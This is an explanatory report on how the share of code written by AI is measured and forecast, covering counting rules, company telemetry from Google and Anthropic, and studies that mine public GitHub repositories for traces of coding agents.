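# How much software AI now writes: measuring the share and forecasting its growth

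## What it means to say that AI wrote the code

An AI code share is the proportion of a stated body of new code that AI wrote. Companies, survey firms and academic researchers all publish such shares, and the figures for 2026 run from about a quarter to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differing definitions. Elias Mercer's article *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, October 2026) compares three such figures. Google gave 75% for its own new code. Respondents to a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, estimated on average that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In a survey for the monitoring company New Relic, two thirds of the managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code output between 51% and 75%. Mercer correctly concludes that averaging these numbers would not give a share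 for the industry.

### From an editor to a live product

A developer edits source files, which are plain text, in a program called an editor. The developer records a set of related edits as a commit, which has a short description and which the team can later undo. The project's repository stores every commit. Several people can work at once, each on a separate branch of the code. When the work on a branch is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the main codebase. Colleagues review the changes, ask for any needed revisions, and merge the changes once satisfied. From time to time, the team packages the main codebase as a numbered release for users.

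Production code, the code that runs in a live product, is often hard to count directly, even for companies, so most counts use merged code as a proxy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats the path from writing code to releasing it as a hierarchy, in which lines make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases.

AI began at the earliest stage of this process and has since moved into later ones. GitHub launched its Copilot assistant in June 2022 as a completion tool, which suggests the next lines while a person types. The person accepts or ignores each suggestion and still does the rest of the work, including the commit, the pull request and the review. Chatbots came next, and developers copied snippets out of them by hand. Coding agents spread from early 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues,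 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to reach a given goal. Software around the model sends it the task. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, editing it or running the project's tests. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished.

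Some agents work beside a developer who watches and approves each step. Others work alone. In May 2025, for example, GitHub began to let developers assign a task to Copilot as they would to a colleague. The agent then works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues point out that products such as Claude Code and Codex now work both ways, so the distinction is less clear.

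The shift from completion tools to agents affects how AI-written code can be counted. A completion tool's output becomes part of a person's commit and, as Robbes and colleagues note, leaves no explicit trace in the repository. An agent can produce whole commits and often signs them as co-author.

### Four choices behind every share

Anyone who publishes a figure for the share of code written by AI has chosen a unit to count, a rule for deciding what AI wrote, a total body of code to measure it against, and a stage at which to count. Publishers often state only one or two of these choices.

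AI's share of code is usually measured in lines. JetBrains' *AI activity and impact*, the documentation for a code-editor maker's dashboard, gives the simplest formula, which divides committed AI-generated lines by the sum of committed AI-generated and human-written lines. Counting lines favours whoever writes in bulk, as agents do. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, commits from the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for human commits. If AI made 20% of a project's commits and they were on average 1.9 times as long as the human ones, AI would have written 32% of the lines.

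A few huge changes can also dominate a line count. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which tracks how soon merged lines are modified, explains its method with an imaginary repository of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. If every line counts equally, 91% of the code has changed, but if every pull request counts equally, only 1% has. The paper's real data had the same problem, with a single pull request containing 41.6% of all the lines from the agent Devin.

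Deciding what counts as written by AI is harder, because so much code is mixed. The basic split is between AI-authored code, which AI generated and people kept without major rewriting, and AI-assisted code, which had any AI help. The *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report 2025* (2025) from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, uses the authored definition. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, draw a similar line between AI-generated code, which came entirely from AI, and AI-involved code, which may include human work. A file with one function from ChatGPT and nine from a person is AI-involved. Mao and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, to accurately separate the purely AI-generated part of a real project.

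Ordinary version history shows that a line changed but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) observes, not whether a person, an AI or both changed it. *Agent Trace* reviews a specification of the same name, with which the editor company Cursor and others are trying to record the origin of code as it appears, labelling it human, AI, mixed or unknown. Even a pull request under an agent's name may contain a person's work. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that a research dataset credits to agents. In 67% of them the agent made every substantive change, in 22% a person also made substantive changes, and in 6% a person made all of them. The histories of the remaining 5% were unclear.

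The share also depends on which code is included in the total. Published shares nearly always cover new code, so we can't infer from a share of 75% how much of the existing codebase AI wrote. The total also depends on whether configuration, documentation and machine-generated files count as code. Of the 4,248 merged pull requests that Rahman and colleagues found, 1,446 changed no source files by their definition. The choice of developers matters too. Everyone in Sonar's survey had used AI at work in the previous year, so the survey left out developers whose share would be zero.

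Publishers of figures on AI's share of code most often leave out the stage at which they counted it. The amount of AI code shrinks from one stage to the next as people ignore suggestions, rewrite drafts and reject pull requests. At Meta, by an account that Robbes and colleagues cite, developers accepted 22% of an early completion tool's suggestions, and the tool produced 8% of the company's code. A careless reader could take either number for the tool's share. Merged code may also wait for a release or never reach one. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when developers adopted agents that work alongside them, their lines of code rose by 741%, their pull requests by 65% and their releases by 20%.

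### One week's code, counted several ways

A hypothetical team merges ten pull requests in a week. People typed four without AI. They wrote three more, totaling 500 lines, with a completion tool, and accepted 150 of those lines from its suggestions, including at least one in every commit. For the eighth, an agent drafted 300 lines in one commit, and a developer rewrote 120 of them in two more commits before asking for review. For the ninth, an agent built a reporting feature by itself, with 1,200 lines in two commits, and a colleague read and merged it unchanged. For the tenth, someone reran an ordinary build tool that doesn't use AI and committed the 2,000-line file it generated.

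| How the code came about | Pull requests | Commits | Merged lines | Lines from AI, kept as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People typed all of it | 4 | 8 | 400 | 0 |
| People typed, with a completion tool | 3 | 6 | 500 | 150 |
| An agent drafted, a developer rewrote part | 1 | 3 | 300 | 180 |
| An agent wrote the whole feature | 1 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| A build tool generated a file | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0 |
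| Total | 10 | 20 | 4,400 | 1,530 |

Here are six defensible answers to the question of how much of the week's code AI wrote.

| Measure | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in pull requests with any AI help, without the generated file | 2,000 of 2,400 | 83% |
| AI-authored lines, without the generated file | 1,530 of 2,400 | 64% |
| Pull requests with at least one AI line | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| AI-authored lines, with the generated file in the total | 1,530 of 4,400 | 35% |
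| Commits that an agent made | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Pull requests that AI wrote whole | 1 of 10 | 10% |

All six rows describe the same work. Real dashboards use similar rules. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, shows customers how many merged pull requests contain at least one line from Claude Code, the rule used in the 50% row. It also counts lines, but leaves out very short ones, such as a lone closing bracket, and describes its metrics as deliberately conservative.

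Leaving out the generated file raises AI's share of lines from 35%, which is too low, to 64%. A crude tool that credited AI with every line nobody had typed would overstate the share at 80%. A good rule excludes such files from both the AI line count and the total, since neither a person nor an AI model composed them.

The share of code attributed to AI can depend on what counts as "major" rewriting. In the mixed pull request, the developer rewrote 40% of the agent's draft. If that is major, a strict reading of the authored definition attributes all 300 lines to the human, and AI's share falls from 64% to 56%. If it is minor, all 300 lines count as AI's and the share rises to 69%. The 64% comes from judging each line separately, and few organisations outside the tool makers have records detailed enough to do that.

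AI's share also depends on the stage at which lines are counted. Suppose the agent had also opened a 600-line pull request that the reviewer rejected. AI would then have written 2,130 of the 3,000 lines the team proposed, or 71%. Or suppose the team shipped its weekly release on Thursday and merged the reporting feature on Friday. AI would then have written 330 of the 1,200 released lines, about 28%, and next week's figure would jump only because of when the feature was merged.

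### Which definition suits which use

Forecasters want a measure that tracks automation. The share of code that is AI-assisted is a poor choice, because it approaches 100% once everybody has switched a tool on, long before AI does most of the writing. The share of merged lines that AI authored works better, provided that the population and the counting rules stay the same from one date to the next. Much of the argument about forecasts has been about whether that condition holds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI might soon be "writing essentially all of the code". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines whether such a milestone had been reached. It asks Anthropic to publish the fraction, if the company thinks it important, with more detail on how it was measured and what it includes. Anthropic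 has since stated in *When AI builds itself* that Claude authored more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, which at least specifies that the count is of merged code.

Managers usually want to know either whether a team has adopted AI tools or whether the tools are worthwhile. For adoption, the share of pull requests with any AI help is easy to measure and good enough. AI's share of the code doesn't show whether the tools are worthwhile, because a team can double its lines of code without shipping more. To judge that, managers should look at releases and what they did for users.

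Regulators have a harder job because they compare companies that would each prefer a counting rule that makes it look good. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that policymakers may face, such as what AI companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. The paper proposes fourteen metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects, but not a code share. Measuring defects in AI-generated work requires a company to tag its AI output, which would also let it compute a code share. If a regulator wanted a code share, the version hardest to manipulate would be AI-authored merged lines, with a published list of excluded files and a separate figure for mixed code, so that companies could not change the total by reclassifying drafts.

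People worried about oversight use the share as a warning that code may be arriving faster than anyone can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) starts from reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless. For judging oversight, the pull-request measure in the example is the worst of the six. It gives 10%, but the one pull request behind that figure held half of the week's lines outside the generated file, and one colleague had to read them all. Comparing the number of AI-authored lines at merge with the number reviewers can properly check in a week addresses the worry more directly than any percentage. The paper counts contributions instead of measuring size. It defines a contribution by its purpose and effect,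 so one may span hundreds of commits, and somebody is accountable for each.

The published figures come from three kinds of methods. Companies count from their own records, mainly the usage logs (telemetry) that coding tools and internal systems keep automatically. Outside researchers search public repositories, either for traces that agents leave in the version history or for signs of AI in the style of the code. Survey firms ask developers to estimate the share. DX, which does this every quarter, acknowledges in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the answers may be biased in both directions.

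## Counting from a company's own records

Companies that make or buy coding tools can log what a model writes as it writes it, instead of inferring it from the finished code. Calculating the share takes only a division, but the company must first decide how to count ambiguous cases. At Google, the treatment of one such case, text that developers paste in, changed the share from 29% to 71%.

### Characters accepted in the editor

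A completion tool works inside the code editor, and the editor can log each keystroke, each paste, each suggestion it displayed and each suggestion the developer took. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, explain how Google turns those events into a share:

share = A ÷ (A + T + P)

Here A is the number of characters that developers accepted from AI suggestions, T the number they typed by hand, and P the number they pasted. Google leaves out pastes of 1,000 characters or more, and pastes of whole files.

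Over four weeks in March 2025, this formula gave 28.7%. Without pasted characters (P), the same logs gave 70.6%. So of every 100 characters Google counted, developers accepted about 29 from AI, typed 12 and pasted 59.

Whether P belongs in the formula depends on where the pasted text came from. When a developer copies a function from another file, neither the developer nor the AI has written anything new, which is a reason to leave pastes out. But some pasted code comes from chatbots, and the formula counts it as code AI didn't write. If chatbots had supplied every pasted character, AI's share in March 2025 would have been 88%. Google also has a separate AI feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, which makes pasting even harder to separate from generating. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, credited that feature with about 2% of the code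 in Google's editor.

The formula also doesn't account for what happens after a developer accepts a suggestion. Google's developers added 62 characters on average each time they accepted one. If a developer then deletes 40 of them, all 62 still count as AI-written, just as characters a developer types and then erases still count as human-written. The result therefore reflects activity in the editor and may differ a good deal from AI's share of merged code.

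The AI fraction also depends on how quickly the tool delivers suggestions. Tabachnyk and colleagues stored recent suggestions so that the tool could reuse them while a developer kept typing. Suggestions appeared faster, developers accepted more of them, and the AI fraction rose by 41% relative to its earlier level (for example, from 20% to 28%), though the model itself had not improved. The fraction is still useful to a product team that wants to know whether developers are adopting its feature, and the Google engineers call it a proxy for productivity. But a forecaster who reads the rise as growing AI ability will be misled.

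### Lines an agent edits

Each edit an agent makes passes through the software around the model, and that software can record the lines added and removed in each session. For Claude Code, Anthropic gives an organisation's administrators daily totals of sessions, lines added and removed, commits and pull requests, and the rates at which users accepted or rejected what the agent's tools proposed.

The total of lines added makes a poor numerator. An agent may write a function, run the tests, see them fail and write the function again, and the log then holds both versions. A company therefore has to work out which of the logged lines reached the merged code. Anthropic does this for Claude Code's customers in four steps:

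1. When a pull request merges, the software extracts the lines that the pull request added.
2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files at around that time. According to Jellyfish's *Claude Code Usage Analytics*, a guide from a company that sells engineering analytics, the window runs from three weeks before the merge to two days after it.
3. It evens out differences in spacing, then compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in those sessions.
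4. It counts the matching lines and reports them beside the total.

Errors can go either way. A developer might type a common line that Claude also happened to write in the same file, and the software would credit Claude. Most of the errors probably run in the other direction. If a branch stays open for two months, Claude's early work on it falls outside the window. In *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, Anthropic says that it counts a line only where it has high confidence in Claude's involvement, and Jellyfish adds that Anthropic leaves out code that developers rewrote heavily, so that the totals run low. (Anthropic calls the matching lines "assisted". Since the test is whether Claude wrote them, they are closer to AI-authored lines in the sense used here.)

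A larger undercount comes from tools that the log doesn't cover. Claude Code's records contain nothing about Copilot or a chatbot in a browser, so if a dashboard shows 55% of lines as written with Claude Code, some of the other 45% may have been written by another model. Even Google has this problem, since some DeepMind teams may use Claude Code alongside Google's own models, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. To measure its whole AI code share, a company has to collect logs from every tool its staff use, including any they use through private accounts.

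### Edits, moves, generated files and deletions

Once the matching is done, the share of merged lines is

AI code share = M ÷ (D − V − G)

where M is the number of new merged lines that match AI output, D is all the lines that merged changes added, V is the lines that somebody only moved from one place to another, and G is the lines that an ordinary build tool generated.

Suppose that a small company merges changes in June that add 10,000 lines.

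| Origin of the added lines | Lines |
|---|---|
| An agent wrote them and nobody changed them | 4,500 |
| An agent wrote them and a person then edited them | 500 |
| An agent moved them from another file | 800 |
| People moved them from another file | 200 |
| A build tool generated them | 1,500 |
| People wrote them | 2,500 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The agent's log for June records 9,000 added lines. Of those, 5,800 reached the merged code in some form, and the agent overwrote or abandoned the other 3,200. A manager who divides the log's total by the merged total gets 90%, which is too high under any definition of AI's share.

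Matching without further corrections gives 53%, but the 800 moved lines can distort that figure. When an agent moves a function to a new file, it may write the whole function out again, so every line matches its output even though a person may have written the function years ago. Removing moved and generated lines from both the numerator and the denominator leaves 4,500 of 7,500 lines, or 60%. To identify moved lines, the company has to check whether each "new" line already existed elsewhere in the codebase.

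The 500 edited lines are mixed code again. Counting them as AI code raises AI's share to 67%, and counting them as human code leaves it at 60%. Reporting them separately takes no extra work and lets a reader apply either rule. The timing of the merge also affects the share, because matching compares code as it stands at that moment. If a person rewrites one of the agent's lines before the merge, the line drops out of M or becomes a mixed line. If the same person makes the same change in July, after the merge, June's figure stays as it was and July gains a human line. Two companies with the same working habits could therefore report different shares because one merges earlier.

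Anthropic's method counts only added lines, so dead code that an agent removed in June wouldn't count toward AI's share. Suppose that, in the same month, the agent removed 2,000 lines and people removed 500. Including those deletions would raise AI's share from 60% (4,500 of 7,500 lines) to 65% (6,500 of 10,000). Most companies should leave deletions out and say so, because version control records a changed line as one removal plus one addition, and a count that includes both would weight edits twice as heavily as new code.

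### Google's path from a quarter to three quarters

Google has published more figures than any other company covered here. In October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at more than a quarter, as reported in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives later figures of "well over 30 percent" in April 2025 and "nearly half" late that year. Pichai's April 2026 post, *Cloud Next '26* (Google, 2026), put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.

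The climb looks less smooth once the earlier, less famous numbers are included. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's "more than a quarter", Chandra and Tabachnyk put the share at 50%. They divided accepted characters by accepted plus typed characters and left out pasted ones.

| Date | Google's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters in the editor, without pastes |
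| October 2024 | More than 25% | New code |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Characters in the editor, with pastes |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | Characters in the editor, without pastes |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | New code |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| January 2026 | More than 50% | Code checked in each week that passed review and stayed in |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved |

Pichai's early figures fit the formula that includes pastes. The 28.7% that this formula gave in March 2025 lies between his October 2024 and April 2025 figures, and AI features other than completion could account for the remaining gap. This explanation is a reasonable guess. By June 2025 his wording was looser. In a podcast interview (transcript on Amplenote), he said that around 30% of Google's code "now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is". Code that "uses" suggestions is only AI-assisted.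 Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) later quoted a figure of more than 50% from Google's Paige Bailey, who used a much stricter rule that counted only code that passed review and was not rolled back.

Google published no formula with its 75% figure. In principle, switching from the paste-inclusive rule to the paste-free one could have raised the share from 29% to 71% with no change in anyone's work. There is no evidence that Google did this, and the phrase "approved by engineers" suggests that it counted reviewed code rather than keystrokes. Still, a reader can't tell how much of the rise from a quarter to three quarters came from AI writing more code and how much came from a change in counting.

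The best evidence that much of the rise is real comes from the one comparison that used the same counting rule at both dates. With pasted text excluded, completion tools supplied 50% of characters in June 2024 and 70.6% in March 2025, before the shift to agents that Pichai described in April 2026. The share is clearly rising, but the sizes of the individual steps are uncertain, and anyone who fits a curve to Pichai's four or five numbers should treat them as coming from at least two different counting rules.

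No newer Google figure had appeared by late October 2026, and EconoTimes was still citing the one from April on the 21st. A day later Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*, reported Pichai's view that the percentage has lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead. The change is sensible for Google, since a share already at 75% can provide little new information, but forecasters may lose the series just as the upper part of the curve becomes visible.

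### Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI

Anthropic defines its figure better. It reports that it could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged to production in May 2026. The company's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of its code. *When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that this higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production. Anthropic thinks the lower figure is also conservative because its attribution process misses some of Claude's work and the lines it can't attribute include generated files that no human wrote.

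Excluding those generated files raises Claude's share. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and a build tool generated another 10, then Claude wrote 80 of the remaining 90, or 89%. The 10 is only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't published how many of its merged lines are generated. The two public numbers may therefore be closer than they look. Anthropic's 80% and a competitor's 80% could also differ by nine points once generated files were excluded from both, if only one company had already excluded them.

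The early figures in Anthropic's series are more doubtful than the later ones. Anthropic puts Claude's share in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the same article, it says that in the preceding years staff had chatbots write short snippets and copied the output into their editors. Code copied this way leaves no session to match it to. Unless Anthropic had some other way of tracing pasted text, its early figure counts only the code it could attribute to Claude, and the true share was higher by an unknown amount. The jump after February 2025 would then reflect both an increase in Claude's writing and Anthropic's new ability to detect it. The share still rose a great deal, since the company's engineers could not have reached 80% by copying and pasting.

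Between those dates, Anthropic also said that 70–90% of code across its teams was written "with Claude Code assistance", according to a Blockchain News article on the launch of the contribution metrics. The range covers teams rather than a company average, and "assistance" may not mean the same thing as "authored" in the May figure, so it would be a mistake to chart its midpoint next to the 80%.

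Microsoft has said much less. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot. The title of a later blog essay, *Is 30% of Microsoft's Code Really AI-Generated?*, applies the top of that range to the whole company. The essay rightly points out that AI code, like copied-and-pasted code before it, can't be reliably recognised without explicit tracking. This was a fair objection to almost any company-wide figure for completion tools and chatbots in 2025, but it is weaker for agents because their edits are logged. Nadella's figure came without an explanation of how Microsoft counted, so it is unclear how far the objection applies to it.

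There is even less public information about OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues cite a figure of "75% or more" without a unit or stage, so it supports the claim that AI writes most of OpenAI's code but not a ranking against Anthropic.

### Where "41% of all code" comes from

Many articles and slide decks claim that AI writes 41% of all code, usually without giving a source. No one has measured that share, and EconoTimes noted that the industry-wide figure was still unknown in October 2026. The claim most likely derives from figures GitHub published for active Copilot users. GitHub put AI's share of their code at 27% in 2022 and later at 46%, and 41% lies between the two.

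People who repeat such a number can change the population it describes, as happened with the 46%. The fact-checking site Lenz collected several repetitions of it. One statistics page correctly gives it as an average for Copilot's active users. Another gives it as the share of code "written by developers on the platform", which would include everybody who keeps code on GitHub, with or without Copilot. If a later repetition leaves out "on the platform", the figure becomes a claim about all code.

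The correct way to go from a tool's users to everyone is a weighted average:

share for everyone = u × (users' share) + (1 − u) × (non-users' share)

where u is the fraction of all code that the tool's users write. If active Copilot users write 30% of a country's code with an AI share of 46%, and everybody else has an AI share of 5%, the national figure is 17%. The formula also runs backwards. For AI to have written 41% of all code with those same two shares, active Copilot users would need to have written 88% of it. In mid-2023, according to ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*, just over a million developers had activated Copilot. That was a lot of customers for a year-old product and a small part of the world's programmers.

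Users also differ from non-users in ways that weighting by headcount won't correct. The people who keep a completion tool switched on are the ones it suits, perhaps because they work in popular languages, on new projects, or on repetitive code. The "active" group leaves out developers who tried the tool and gave up, whose code it handled badly. So giving Copilot to everyone in 2023 would probably have produced an average well under 46%.

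The acceptance rates from those years are only of historical interest. GitHub reported in 2023 that developers accepted 30% of Copilot's suggestions. The rate for Meta's early tool was 22%. Google's rate rose from 37% in June 2024 to 45% in March 2025. An acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number displayed, and Google counts a suggestion as displayed only if it stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. A tool that made suggestions rarely, and only when its confidence score was high, could have an acceptance rate of 90% and still write almost none of the code.

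### Who does the counting

Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell AI coding tools, so reporting a high AI share in their own code also advertises their products. Pichai's 75% figure appeared in a post for Google's cloud customers, in a passage describing Google as "customer zero" for its own technology. The figure may still be accurate, and Anthropic chose conservative counting rules despite having the same incentive. But each company decides when to publish and how to define the share, and a company whose share had fallen would have little reason to announce it.

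Managers also push the number up by setting targets for AI use. Meta has formal targets for its engineering teams, and for 2026 it expects 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) described Meta's goal as "similar levels" to Google's, but Meta's goal counts engineers who pass a threshold, not the share of code. If all engineers committed equal amounts and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet its target with AI involved in 49% of its code. An engineer can also work toward such a target by asking an agent to make a change that would have taken ten seconds by hand. The logs would record these edits accurately but would no longer measure what the engineer needed.

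Some of the Google employees whose work is counted in the 75% are unimpressed with the company's AI. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff joking that it is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder. The memes aren't a representative sample of staff opinion, and complaints about quality are not evidence that the 75% figure is wrong.

The most serious weakness is that nobody outside these companies can check their figures, because the logs and the code are both private. An auditor could test whether a published share is roughly right using a random sample of a few hundred merged changes, with the matching logs and the list of excluded files. The company could share these under a confidentiality agreement.

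Even so, a company's own logs are the best available data on how much code AI writes. Most commercial code sits in private repositories that outside researchers never see. Logs record an agent's edits whether or not the agent signed the commit, and they preserve the agent's draft from before a person changed it, so a company can measure how much gets rewritten. Logs also make experiments possible. Google's team randomly assigned more than 2,500 engineers to each of two versions of its completion tool for two weeks and found that giving the model more context raised the AI fraction by 11%, a difference too small for a survey to detect reliably.

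If a company keeps the same counting rule, the trend in its AI share is informative even where the level is debatable. But the company has to start recording early. Jellyfish notes that with one common way of exporting Claude Code's data, the records begin on the day a customer turns the export on. A company that starts measuring a year after its engineers adopted agents may have no logged baseline to compare with.

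## Finding traces of coding agents in public repositories

Outside researchers don't have access to companies' logs, so they search the stored history of many projects for patterns such as the marks that coding agents leave, a method called repository mining. It mostly yields shares of projects, commits or pull requests, which aren't directly comparable with the shares of lines that Google or Anthropic publish.

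### The marks that agents leave

A developer who wants an agent to work well in a project usually gives it written instructions. Guidance files, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex and many other agents, describe the project's layout, conventions and test commands. Configuration files hold settings, such as which commands the agent may run without asking. Both kinds of file have conventional names, so a script can find them by listing a project's files.

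Some developers keep files such as CLAUDE.md on their own machines and add their names to the project's ignore file, which lists what version control should leave out. The ignore file is usually public, and if it mentions CLAUDE.md, somebody on the project has probably used Claude Code.

Agents also mark the changes they make. By default, Claude Code ends a commit message with a line that names Claude as co-author. A few agents commit under their own accounts. Codex mostly works through pull requests, on branches whose names begin with "codex/", and some agents label their pull requests.

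*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) lists the marks left by several dozen agents and how many matches GitHub's search returned for each on 20 October 2025. The table gives the most common mark of each kind for four popular agents.

| Agent | Files or folders | Commits that name the agent | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,000 | 2,700,000 | 20,700 |
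| Cursor | 98,300 | 206,000 | 209,000 |
| Copilot | 45,300 | 190,000 | 338,000 |
| Codex | 3,300 | 305 | 2,100,000 |

Searching only commit messages would have found millions of commits from Claude Code and almost nothing from Codex, although Codex had opened about two million branches. Searching only branch names would have undercounted Claude Code instead.

### How many projects use agents

For their main study, Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 such rules covering 63 agents. They left out marks that flagged too many projects that hadn't used an agent. For example, the agent Aider recommends a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but plenty of projects have a file of that name for human readers. They then checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, and found no clear false alarms among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. The rules'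 flags are nearly always correct, so the larger detection errors come from agent use that the rules miss.

The sample came from a catalogue of GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars (a star is a user's public bookmark). In August 2025 the authors kept every project that met four conditions:

- it was not a fork, meaning a copy of another repository
- it had at least 5,000 lines of code
- it had at least 100 commits
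- somebody had committed to it in the previous three months

GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of repositories, of which 130,621 met the selection criteria. Some of these had disappeared by the time of the analysis, and about 500 held only personal settings. Excluding both groups left 128,018.

On 21 February 2026 the study listed each project's files, read its ignore file, and searched its commits and pull requests since January 2025. It found agent files in 12,861 projects. Another 2,606 mentioned such files only in the ignore file, and 12,951 showed agent activity only in commits or pull requests. Together that is 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. A high estimate of 28.66% allows for projects whose agents left no trace.

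The same group repeated the search in April, on the older projects and on a new sample of projects that began after August 2025 (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*).

| April 2026 | New projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the sample | 12,794 | 127,670 |
| Agent files in the repository | 6,169 | 15,685 |
| Agent files only in the ignore file | 1,511 | 3,083 |
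| Agent activity only in commits or pull requests | 1,510 | 15,015 |
| Conservative estimate | 9,190 (71.83%) | 33,783 (26.46%) |
| High estimate | 9,742 (76.15%) | 41,990 (32.89%) |

The conservative estimate is the sum of the three rows above it. For new projects, that is 6,169 + 1,511 + 1,510 = 9,190, or 71.83% of 12,794.

The high estimate takes one more step. It starts from the 7,680 new projects that have a file trace of either sort, all of which have presumably used an agent. Of these, 5,624 also show agent activity in their commits or pull requests, which is 73.23%. So a search of commits and pull requests finds roughly 73 of every 100 projects that use agents. If it does equally well among the 5,114 projects with no file trace, then the 1,510 it found there are 73.23% of the true number:

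1,510 ÷ 0.7323 ≈ 2,062

Adding the 7,680 gives 9,742 projects, or 76.15%.

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count the fish in a lake. They net some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what fraction of a second catch is marked. The method fails if some fish are harder to catch both times, and the same table shows a similar problem with agents. Among new projects that keep their agent files in the open, 77% show agent activity in commits, compared with 58% of those that mention the files only in the ignore file. Developers who hide one kind of trace tend to hide the other too. Using 58% instead of 73% in the formula raises the high estimate for new projects to about 80%. For older projects, using 49% instead of 65% raises it from 33% to 39%. Robbes and colleagues call their February version of this estimate a very rough approximation.

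The trend in the older projects is easier to trust than the level, because the sample and method changed little. The conservative figure rose from about 15% in October 2025 to 22% in February 2026 and 26% in April. But it counts every project that has ever used an agent, including one that merged a single agent commit in March 2025 and never used an agent again. The figure can therefore rise even in a month when many projects stop using agents.

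The gap between 26% and 72% is harder to interpret. New projects do adopt agents more readily, since even within the older sample, the youngest tenth had agent files far more often than the rest. But the sampling rules probably widen the gap. To enter the new sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, and agents make that much easier. GitHub data summarised in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) show that new repositories with an agent configuration file average eight times as many commits as those without one. If projects with agents were four times as likely to meet the sample's thresholds as projects without, 72% of the sample would correspond to only 39% of all new projects. The factor of four is a guess, and Robbes and colleagues mention this bias but don't estimate its size.

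The new sample is also unusual because many of its projects are tools for AI agents, built by people who would naturally use agents. One developer accounts for 110 of the adopting projects, more than Microsoft does.

### How many commits agents make

That 72% of new projects use agents does not mean that agents wrote 72% of anything. For each adopting project, Robbes and colleagues also computed a commit ratio:

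commit ratio = commits with an agent trace ÷ (commits with an agent trace + commits by people)

The figures count only from the day the first trace appeared and leave out ordinary bots, such as those that update dependencies. In April the median ratio was close to 30% in new adopting projects and 10% in older ones. A quarter of the new projects were above about 75%. These medians come from charts that break the projects down by programming language. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that only 52% of new projects with agent files and visible agent commits had a ratio above 20%. That would make the median a little over 20%, so the 30% is best treated as a rough figure.

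The ratio is the share of commits that are AI-assisted. A co-author line shows that an agent took part, but not which lines it wrote. When a team squashes a pull request, merging all its commits into one, the merged commit counts as AI-assisted even if a person wrote half of it. This raises the ratio, as does starting the count at adoption, because the denominator then excludes all earlier commits.

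Agents' share of public commits was far smaller than the share of projects that had adopted them. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code signed 2.6 million of the 57.8 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 16 March 2026, or 4.5%. All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5%. In the same season, a quarter or more of established projects had some trace of an agent. The share of commits was lower because most of those projects used agents for a minority of their commits, and many public repositories didn't use them at all.

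*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) compares the share of repositories that have agent instructions with the share of commits that disclose AI help in widely used open-source packages, and the two are only loosely connected.

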